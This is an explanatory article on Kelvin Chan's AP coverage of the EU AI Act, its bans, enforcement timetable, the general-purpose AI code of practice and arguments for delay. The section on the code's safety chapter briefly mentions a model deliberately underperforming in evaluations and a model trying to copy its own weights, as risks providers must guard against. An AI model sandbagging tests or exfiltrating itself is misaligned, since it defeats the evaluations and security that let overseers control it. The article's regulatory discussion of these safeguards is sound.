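# Kelvin Chan's reporting on the EU AI Act's implementation and the code of practice for general-purpose AI

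## Chan's reports, the Act's timetable and the first bans

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a handful of uses came first, in February 2025. Rules for general-purpose AI models followed in August 2025. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks and go into many products. Most of the remaining rules were scheduled to apply in 2026 and 2027. The European Commission, the EU's executive, shares enforcement with authorities in the 27 member states.

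Kelvin Chan covers European technology regulation from London as a business writer for the Associated Press (AP). Newspapers, broadcasters and websites reprint the news agency's stories, sometimes without the reporter's name, so the byline on each report needs checking before the report is attributed to Chan.

### The reports and their credits

The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. *Europe's world-first AI rules get final approval from lawmakers* (Chan, 2024), published that day, explained in question-and-answer form how the law works, what it bans and when it would take effect. PBS News lists the story under Chan's name. Quartz also credits Michelle Chapman, another AP business writer, but it adds Chapman's name to nearly all the Chan stories it lists, so the PBS credit is probably more accurate.

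Nothing shows that Chan wrote AP's report of 1 August 2024, the day the Act took effect. ABC News' reprint, *The European Union's world-first artificial intelligence rules are officially taking effect*, has no byline, and neither does a second copy. AP's story of 11 February 2025 from the AI summit in Paris names him only as a contributor. His byline appears at the foot of AP's report of 10 July 2025, *EU unveils AI code of practice to help businesses comply*, which covers the voluntary document that model developers can follow to show compliance.

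He was still reporting on AI in September 2026, when Fortune ran a story by him and Catherina Gioino on King Charles III's warning to AI companies. The Gazette, an American newspaper site, carries his reports on European investigations of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. None of these outlets lists a piece by him on the February 2025 bans, the drafts of the code or the November 2025 amendments, but their lists are partial, so he may have written one.

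### Risk levels and dates

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out. Article 5 prohibits practices whose risk lawmakers judged unacceptable. High-risk systems may go on sale only if they meet a list of requirements. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, gives examples including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The next level down requires disclosure, so people must know when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes need a label. The Act leaves everything else, such as spam filters, to voluntary codes of conduct.

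The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, outside these four levels. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, such as the risk of large-scale cyberattacks.

The original timetable is in Article 113, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces. It makes 2 August 2026 the general starting date and then lists exceptions:

- **2 February 2025:** the definitions and the bans.
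- **2 August 2025:** the rules for general-purpose models, the chapter on governance and the chapter on penalties. Article 101, which allows the Commission to fine model providers, had to wait another year.
- **2 August 2027:** the rules for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring had no exception, so the general date of August 2026 applied to them. An amending law of June 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both high-risk dates.

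### The eight prohibited practices

Article 5 as lawmakers adopted it in 2024 contains eight bans. Nearly all include a threshold or an exception in the same sentence. The table follows the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Article 5(1) | Practice | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a person's behaviour | Only where they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm |
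| (b) | Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation | The same harm threshold |
| (c) | Social scoring: rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits | Only where the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or treatment out of proportion to the behaviour |
| (d) | Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only where the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality; tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts stay legal |
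| (e) | Building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage | None in the text |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| (g) | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religion or beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data; some categorising in law enforcement |
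| (h) | Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Searches for certain victims and missing persons; imminent threats to life and terrorist threats; suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years |

Before police can use an exception in (h), their country must pass a law that allows it. The force must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and get permission from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency it may start without permission, but it must ask within 24 hours and delete everything if permission is refused. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, points out that the ban in (h) covers only use, while the other seven also forbid selling the system or putting it into service.

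The Commission's guidelines use examples to narrow several of the bans further. A lender's credit scoring can remain legal under (c), but an insurer would break the rule by using people's spending data to decide who may buy life insurance. A collection of scraped faces used only to train or test a model falls outside (e), as long as nobody uses it to identify the people in it.

Critics thought the bans too narrow. *As of February 2025* (2025), by the civil society group AlgorithmWatch, describes the bans on crime prediction, biometric sorting and emotion recognition as only partial. Article 5 does not stop police from running facial recognition on recorded footage. The Act also exempts systems that serve only national security, and a European company may still export a system that it could not sell at home. These points follow from the Act's text, but the group's reading of the ban on biometric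 sorting is more open to dispute. The group says the ban does not apply to law enforcement at all, whereas the European Commission reads the exception as one for labelling and filtering datasets, by police among others. The wording of Article 5(1)(g) could support either reading, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

### A worked example: the webcam at work

Suppose a company installs software that watches its call-centre staff through their webcams and gives managers a score for each worker's frustration or enthusiasm. Article 5(1)(f) bans this use because the software infers workers' emotions in the workplace. The vendor breaks the ban by selling the tool for this purpose, and the employer breaks it by using the tool. Building the software in-house would not avoid the ban, because the guidelines count in-house deployment as putting a system into service. Signed consent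 forms would not help either, since the text has no exception for consent. The only exception is for medical or safety reasons, which do not include making phone calls livelier.

Whether the ban applies depends on whom a system monitors and what it detects. Inside Privacy reports that, under the guidelines, the same company could analyse its customers' voices without breaching the ban, because the ban protects workers and not callers. The tool would then count as a high-risk system, and the company would have to tell callers about it. The ban also does not apply if a haulage firm uses a camera to notice that a driver is tired and suggest a break, because the Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions. AlgorithmWatch lists tiredness among the things an employer may no longer detect, but that is wrong on the Commission's reading, which a recital of the Act (one of the explanatory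 paragraphs before its articles) supports.

### Why the bans began without enforcement

If the call-centre company switched its software on in March 2025, it broke the law at once, but no authority yet had powers under the Act to stop it. Lawmakers acknowledged in another recital that the bans would take full effect only once enforcement was in place. They wrote that the bans should still start early because the risks were serious and because people could use the bans in other proceedings, such as civil suits.

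Companies had to comply with the bans from Sunday, 2 February 2025, two days before the Commission published its guidelines on how to interpret them. The guidelines are well over 100 pages long and are not legally binding. The version published that day was a draft in English whose content had been approved. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, dates the versions in all official EU languages to 29 July 2025, almost six months after the bans began.

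AFP's *EU sets out guidance on banning harmful AI uses* (2025) reported on 4 February that member states had until August to name a regulator to enforce the bans. Many missed that date. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 countries, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), written for the European Parliament's research service.

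Because of the way Article 113 is drafted, even a country that met the deadline could have fines in force for a year before any authority had the Act's powers to collect evidence for them. The chapter on penalties applied from August 2025, including fines for prohibited practices of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Article 113 does not bring forward the chapter containing Article 74, which gives national authorities their power to investigate AI systems. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* warned that the investigatory powers would not apply in full from August 2025, despite widespread reports that they would.

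The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the list of bans, also gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement and says that countries were still designating their authorities that May. Any account of an Article 5 fine from before August 2026 is therefore doubtful. Most member states that took part in the review saw no need to change the list, but they also said they had hardly any practical experience to judge it by, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the bans work.

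Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes how three bodies share the work. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, handles AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's institutions. National authorities cover the rest, which would normally include the call-centre company. According to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), a national authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days. Smaller firms face the lower of the two ceilings on fines.

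Public sources show no fine or formal decision under Article 5 by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for such a case, and in August the Commission reminded member states that they still had to designate their authorities and fund them properly. Regulators handled the best-known European AI scandal of the period under other laws. After Grok produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, Chan reported in The Gazette on an inquiry by Ireland's privacy regulator and a formal EU investigation of Musk's platform X, which the Commission opened under the EU's law on online platforms. Article 5 did not specifically ban such images at the time, but lawmakers added a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026.

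### What AP told readers in 2024

AP's unsigned report of 1 August 2024 gets the outline of the Act right. It gives the correct months for the bans and the general-purpose rules, names the AI Office as enforcer of the latter, and lists examples of uses that the Act does ban. But it also says "Chatbots must be informed that they're interacting with a machine," when the Act requires that the people using them be informed.

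Its account of the fines is too broad. In ABC News' copy, companies face fines of up to 7% of annual global revenue, whichever rule they break. The Commission's press release of the same day, reposted in European Office of Cyprus' *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force*, gave 7% as the limit for banned uses and 3% for violations of other obligations. Chan's bylined reports of March 2024 and July 2025 similarly state that violations "could draw" fines of €35 million or 7%. That is the correct maximum, but a reader could easily mistake it for the usual fine. Developers of general-purpose models, the companies that feature most in this coverage, face a maximum of €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher, for breaking the model rules.

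Both 2024 reports also said the complete set of rules would be in force by mid-2026. This was already wrong when they were published, because the original Article 113 gave high-risk products until August 2027.

The August report's most misleading phrase for anyone trying to plan was "blanket ban by February". The ban was not a blanket one, since the report itself referred to "some types" of predictive policing. The report also left out police facial recognition, which has the most elaborate exceptions. Chan had done better in March, when he mentioned the facial recognition ban along with its exception for serious crimes such as kidnapping and terrorism. He also told readers that each country would set up its own watchdog to take complaints. He was less exact when he wrote that countries would have to ban the prohibited systems within six months, because an EU regulation binds companies directly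 and national parliaments did not need to pass a ban. Governments did have to appoint and equip the watchdogs, and neither report warned that the bans would start before the watchdogs could act.

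## What the code of practice asks, and how Chan reported it

### How the code works in law

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models, inform the companies that build products on them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, who must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

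These articles leave a lot open. Article 55, for example, requires providers to report incidents "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The code of practice fills in such gaps, here by setting deadlines of between two and 15 days depending on the harm. It creates no legal obligations of its own, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

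Providers may sign the code at any time. Those that do not sign must show by other means that they meet the same two articles, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, also expects signatories to face fewer audits, while other providers may need gap analyses, independent evaluations and much more documentation (*GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). On 1 August 2025 the AI Office and the AI Board, on which every member state has a seat, published an assessment that found the code adequate for demonstrating compliance.

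But signing the code does not protect a company from enforcement. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) states at the start that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so the AI Office could find that a company had followed the code and still broken the law. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents.

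### Drafting

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers, small businesses, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that nearly 1,400 participants joined the first round. It dates the start of drafting to July 2024, which is probably too early, because the chairs of the safety chapter wrote on 10 July 2025 that the Commission had appointed them nine months before.

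The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the experts missed that date. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, 23 days before the model rules began to apply. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* noted that the Commission still had not published its guidance on which companies counted as providers of general-purpose models.

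The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. The lower count is a poor measure of strictness, since the ten commitments contain 32 measures. The experts clearly tightened the copyright text. Earlier drafts asked only for "reasonable efforts" to keep crawlers away from piracy sites, whereas the final version requires providers to exclude those sites, as the Irish law firm William Fry explains in *EU publishes final draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

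### Transparency and copyright

The transparency chapter has three measures, which Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces in full. A signatory must record a standard set of facts about each model before release, keep the record up to date, and retain old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. The experts supplied a form that covers the model's size and architecture, how the company trained it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy it used.

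Companies that want to build the model into their own products receive the parts of this record meant for them without having to ask. They can also request anything else they need to understand the model's limits or to meet their own duties under the Act, and the provider normally has 14 days to answer. The AI Office receives its parts only on request, and it must give a legal basis and a purpose. The code encourages publication but does not require it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these requirements unless the model has systemic risk.

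Copyright takes up five measures. The background is an exception in EU law that allows text and data mining of works to which the user has lawful access, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right. The copy of the chapter hosted by the Future of Life Institute sets out what signatories must do:

- write a single copyright policy and make someone responsible for it;
- keep crawlers from getting around paywalls, and exclude websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers on a commercial scale;
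- obey robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers what to leave alone, along with other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs;
- build in safeguards against output that reproduces protected training material, and ban infringing uses in the terms of service;
- name a contact for rightsholders and deal with their complaints.

Robots.txt was the most contested item. Its designers did not have copyright in mind, and rightsholders argue that it gives them too few options, but Marcelin and Apraxine found that rightsholders had not agreed on a replacement. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, sided with rightsholders in asking for a full commitment to every standardised opt-out, and credited the experts with strengthening the final version. Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations, was less satisfied. In *Final AI Code of Practice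 published*, it objected to the words "on a commercial scale" and asked whether a piracy site would count only once it appeared on an official list.

Two limits matter more in practice. A company can follow the whole chapter and still infringe copyright, because following it only helps to prove that the company has a proper policy, while courts decide whether any particular copying was lawful. The crawling measures cover only crawlers that the company runs or has others run for it. For data that third parties have already scraped, the chapter says only that copyright law still applies.

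### One provider above the threshold

The third chapter applies to far fewer companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. If a company that has signed the whole code is training such a model and plans to sell access to it in the EU, it must notify the Commission and then meet the following deadlines.

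| When | What the company owes the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | An approved safety and security framework, which the AI Office sees in full within five business days of approval |
| By release | A report on the model; up to 15 business days late if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
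| Every six months after release | An updated report, if the model is among the company's most capable and has changed |
| After a serious incident | A first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights |
| Within 60 days of resolving the incident | A final report with an analysis of the causes |

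The framework describes how the company will judge risk. The company must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as threats to privacy or to democratic processes. For each of the four compulsory risks, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and estimates when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is a template based largely on the chapter.

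The company's evaluators must then test the model. They must try to draw out everything it can do, at least as well as a realistic attacker would, and guard against deliberate underperformance by the model. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The company must also bring in qualified evaluators who do not depend on it financially, unless the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed or an early search found nobody suitable. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether to release the model.

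The company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable with a margin for error. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Its security must at least withstand a group roughly equal to ten experienced hackers working for several months on a budget of up to €1 million. It must also withstand insiders, including the model itself if it tries to copy its own weights. The security requirement does not apply if a more capable model is already free to download.

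Finally, someone in the company must be responsible for all of this. The chapter assumes that a board committee oversees the process and that the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. These provisions still needed explaining a year after publication, and in October 2026 the Publications Office of the EU issued the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for providers.

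The weak point is that the company defines acceptable risk itself. It must justify the definition to the AI Office, attach every relevant test result and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so it cannot simply assert that the model is safe. But the justification constrains the company only if the AI Office has people able to challenge it. The chairs and vice-chairs made much the same point in a statement on the day of publication, which accompanies Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

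The chairs also worried that duties meant for the most advanced models would fall on developers of less advanced ones. They had written the chapter for about five to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, were among the first to sign. An earlier version of the European Commission's list has 28 full signatories. The latest version, in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21. Eight names, none of them a major model developer, have been removed, and one has been added. The Commission gives no reason for the removals.

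The 21 include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

The total is a poor guide to the code's reach, because a company with no systemic-risk model has no commitments under the safety chapter unless it opts in. Many of the smaller signatories are probably in this position. The largest developers take on more substantial commitments. In July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code.

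### Chan's report of 10 July 2025

Chan reported on the code the day it came out, in ten paragraphs and roughly 350 words. He correctly told readers that the code was voluntary, that it covered transparency, copyright and the safety of the most advanced systems, and that the AI Office would not enforce the underlying rules for at least a year. "At least" was accurate because the Commission's release gave one year for new models and two for models already on the market. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported on 2 August 2026 that enforcement had begun that day.

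He was less accurate about whom the code is for. The Associated Press story first presents it as help for "thousands of businesses in the 27-nation bloc using the technology". The Commission's release that day was about providers of general-purpose models, and the first signatories numbered in the dozens. A business that only uses a model, such as a bank that answers customers' letters with ChatGPT, does not sign the code. Chan's third paragraph adds to the confusion by referring to model providers "looking to integrate them into their products". In the transparency chapter, the companies that integrate models are mostly the providers' customers, who receive the information.

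Chan's version has some merit. The documentation helps those customers meet their own duties under the Act, and the Commission described the code as a tool to "help industry comply". But the benefit to them is indirect. The Decoder, a technology news site, avoided the problem by stating that the transparency and copyright sections apply to providers of general-purpose AI.

Chan's figure for the fine is also misleading because it is the maximum for prohibited practices, not the lower one for model providers. The 2026 amendments kept the lower cap, as the European Commission's *Article 101* shows. The law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act Decoded*, lists the two maximums separately.

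| Worldwide annual turnover | Maximum for a prohibited practice | Maximum for breaking the model rules |
|---|---|---|
| €500 million | €35 million | €15 million |
| €10 billion | €700 million | €300 million |

At €500 million in revenue, the fixed sums and the percentages are equal. Above that level only the percentages apply, so the figure in the story is seven-thirds of the one for model providers. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the story's figure is €400 million too high.

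Chan's sentence is defensible on a close reading, because it directly follows a clause about banned uses and "violations" could mean violations of those bans. But few readers would take it that way in a story about general-purpose models that mentions no other penalty. The Associated Press copy in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution has the same wording, so the error did not come from an editor at one newspaper.

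The story also leaves out what a company can be fined for. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act, mishandled a request for information, ignored a measure the Commission requested or refused access to its model. Departing from the code is not itself an offence. The provider has a right to respond before any decision, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must consider commitments under the code when it sets the amount, which presumably favours companies that kept them, although Article 101 does not state this.

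Chan gave two paragraphs to critics: Meta, US Vice President JD Vance, and more than 40 European companies that had asked for a two-year delay. One of those companies, Mistral, later signed the code in full. For the other side, Chan cited the Commission's executive vice president, Henna Virkkunen, who called the code an important step towards safe and transparent models. None of the critics was responding to the final text. Vance had spoken in February, the companies had written their letter before publication, and Meta did not announce its refusal to sign until the following week.

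Chan's story does not quote the people who wrote the code, independent safety researchers, rightsholders or civil society groups. A short wire story on the day of publication cannot quote everyone, and some reactions came too late for it, such as COMMUNIA's assessment, dated 21 July. The chairs' statement came out the same day as the story, though possibly after Chan had filed. It defended the code from outside the Commission and warned that the AI Office was short of staff. Rightsholders had spent months asking for stricter copyright terms. The story includes neither view, and the only complaint it reports is that Europe regulates too much.

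## The case for delaying or simplifying the rules

The critics in Chan's report of 10 July 2025 wanted different things. The European companies asked for more time, Meta objected to the EU's approach to AI models, and US Vice President JD Vance opposed strict AI regulation in general.

### The companies' letter

The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published its "Stop the Clock" letter on 3 July 2025. The signatories asked the Commission to propose a two-year pause on the rules for general-purpose models, due to apply a month later, and the rules for high-risk systems, due in August 2026. They did not ask to suspend the bans, which already applied.

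The signatories accepted that AI needs regulation, but complained that EU rules were unclear and overlapping, that guidelines and standards were unfinished, and that the code of practice had still not appeared. They argued that a two-year delay would give companies time to prepare and lawmakers time to simplify the rules. Otherwise, they said, Europe would struggle to produce leading AI companies, and its other industries would be slow to adopt AI.

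Chan reported the length of the pause and the complaint about overlapping rules. He did not mention that standards and guidance were missing, which was the most concrete reason for a delay, or specify which rules the companies wanted to postpone.

Sources differ on the number of signatories. Chan wrote "more than 40". The Financial Times counted 44 chief executives, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025), and AFP counted 46 in The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. RCR Wireless News' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* lists 50, but four are associations or the initiative itself, which leaves 46 companies. The initiative's page later listed 58 names, so more people probably signed after the first reports.

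One objection is that most signatories only use AI or build products on other companies' models. A few, such as Mistral, develop general-purpose models themselves. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter matters only to a "small number of providers", so Lufthansa and the supermarket chain Carrefour had little to fear from the August 2025 rules. The objection is much weaker for the high-risk rules. Philips makes medical equipment, Personio sells software for personnel departments and BNP Paribas lends money, and the Act has high-risk categories in all three fields.

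The letter's main weakness is that it identifies no conflicting provisions and gives no estimate of costs. Later documents were more specific. The European AI Forum (EAIF, 2025), whose head signed the letter, asked for 12 to 24 more months for the high-risk rules. It also wanted lawmakers to delete or clarify Article 4, which required companies to make sure their staff understood AI. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* proposes moving the high-risk rules closer to the laws for each sector.

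The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposed amendments that November, describes a mismatch between the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR generally prohibits using sensitive data such as ethnicity. The AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that need such data to find and correct bias, but the exception did not cover companies that wanted to check lower-risk systems for the same bias.

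### The missing standards

The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. For example, a system must be accurate and robust, and people must be able to oversee it. Technical standards turn these requirements into specifications engineers can work to. If a company follows the standards, the law presumes its system complies, and in some cases the company can assess the system itself instead of paying an outside body.

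In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write these standards, but they missed the deadline of 31 August 2025. The member states' delays in appointing authorities could also hold up the approval of the outside bodies that assess some systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes both delays.

In a Commission consultation, 77.5% of the companies developing AI said their main difficulty was the delay in standards and other compliance tools. In a separate panel, 30% of small businesses were unsure what the Act covered and which rules applied to them, while 18% mentioned access to standards and guidance.

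Standards are voluntary, so a company could comply without them, but it would have to work out for itself what was good enough. Consumer groups and other NGOs warned that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in compliance, and EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) opposed any delay.

Missing standards are a strong reason to delay the rules for high-risk systems but a weak one for general-purpose models. Model providers were waiting for the code, which came out a week after the companies' letter. That left them little time before 2 August, but it hardly justified a two-year pause, especially since the Commission could not fine them for another year.

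### Meta and Google on the code

On 18 July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, explained why the company would not sign the code. He said it created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He shared the European companies' concerns and said over-reach would hold back the most advanced models in Europe and the businesses that build on them.

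Paul, Weiss quotes an assurance that the code helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". This answers the legal point, but the experts could still have written measures that go further than the Act. Kaplan's published remarks do not identify any such measures, so the claim that they exist needs checking against the text.

Article 53(1)(c) of the Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs. The code's rules for crawlers stay close to this, and Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) describes the measure on lawful access as in line with the article. The measure on infringing output is a better example for Meta. The article does not mention output, yet signatories must build in safeguards against infringement even when another company puts the model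 into its own product. Defenders of the code can answer that a copyright policy would be incomplete if it ignored what the model reproduces. The experts had also softened this part. COMMUNIA notes that they dropped a measure against "memorisation", the storing of training material in the model itself.

Meta has a stronger case on outside testing. A recital of the Act allows either internal or independent external tests of models with systemic risk, but the code makes external evaluators the default. It exempts models that are as safe as one already assessed, though a newcomer could rarely use this exemption. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* points out that a company usually has the information needed for this comparison only about its own models.

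So the code does narrow a choice the Act leaves open. "Far beyond" is still an exaggeration, because both measures add detail to duties already in the Act. Refusing to sign also seems a poor way to avoid legal uncertainty, since Meta must now persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

Others in the industry made similar complaints. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that Musk's xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". The technology lobby group CCIA said the final text still placed a "disproportionate burden" on providers, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025).

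Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* warns that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could harm European AI, but it does not specify which measures it means. The fear about trade secrets looks overstated, because companies do not have to publish their documentation. The worry about speed is more plausible, because the required tests and reports take time even though providers do not need the AI Office's permission to release a model.

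Google still signed the code, and did not opt out of any measure, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). This suggests that Google found the code bearable, or at least preferable to proving compliance another way. Its signing does not show that the code is cheap to follow, or that a smaller developer could follow it as easily.

### Vance in Paris

Chan contributed to *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025), AP's report on Vance's speech at the summit on 11 February 2025. Vance compared AI to the steam engine and argued that a new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation deterred innovators from taking risks. He also accused foreign governments of "tightening the screws" on American technology firms, so he was defending US commercial interests as well as a general principle.

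*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a sympathetic account from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, describes Vance's position as "permissionless innovation", meaning that developers should be free to try things without asking first. The best argument for this view is that the downside of caution is hard to see, because people notice when an AI system does harm but nobody can point to the useful products that companies never built.

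Commission President Ursula von der Leyen replied at the same summit that AI "needs the confidence of the people" and has to be safe. On this view, rules can speed up adoption because people are more willing to use products they trust. She also conceded part of Vance's point by promising to cut red tape.

When Vance gave his warning, the bans had applied for nine days and the rules for models and high-risk systems had not yet taken effect, so there was almost no experience to support or refute his prediction. Not all American AI companies agreed with him. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saw no need for further restrictions in Europe, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" to address urgent challenges, including the risks of AI.

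### What compliance costs

The best-known official estimates of compliance costs date from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) broke compliance into tasks, estimated how long each would take and discussed the results with industry. They assumed a product that cost €170,000 to develop. The Commission's own estimate that year was lower.

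| Source | What the estimate covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues | Five requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, for one product | €29,277 |
| Renda and colleagues | The same, minus work that companies would do anyway and savings from experience | About €18,700 |
| Renda and colleagues | A new quality management system (the company's procedures for ensuring compliance) | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year |
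| European Commission | A high-risk system from a company that follows standard business procedures | About €10,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification in some cases |

For a manufacturer that already has good procedures, the Act might add 6–11% to the cost of developing this product, excluding any verification costs. A small company starting from nothing would pay the full €29,277 and also have to set up a quality management system, bringing its first-year bill to about €222,000 to €359,000, or 1.3 to 2.1 times its development costs. It could spread much of this over later products, and the Act allows the very smallest firms to use a simpler system. But the example shows that an average cost per product can hide a serious problem for some companies.

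Opponents of the Act have also produced much larger figures. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated in 2021 that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS, the research institute that led the official study, rejected this estimate in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). CEPS explained that the think tank had apparently applied a 17% compliance cost to all AI spending, when only about 10% of systems would be high-risk, and that it had also ignored work that companies do anyway. Tech Monitor reported that the think tank's analyst stood by his figures for small companies, which rest on the cost of a new quality management system. He had a point about those companies, but it does not support the €31 billion estimate, which The Parliament Magazine has since repeated in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

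The official figures are probably too low in one respect, because Renda and colleagues left out the cost of external lawyers and consultants. The German AI Association (2026), a lobby group whose representative signed the companies' letter, gives two anonymous examples that bear on this cost. A mid-sized industrial AI company said it had spent "enormous resources" on staff and consultants, and a small legal technology firm said it faced about 1,000 pages of regulatory material.

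The Commission's estimate of the cost of missing standards is also shaky. Its staff calculated that compliance would cost 34% more without the standards, based on a survey of companies that had volunteered to apply parts of the Act early. Only 44 companies responded to the survey, and the percentages suggest that only 15 or 30 answered this question. The staff appear to have counted the 40% who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Excluding them raises the estimate to about 57%.

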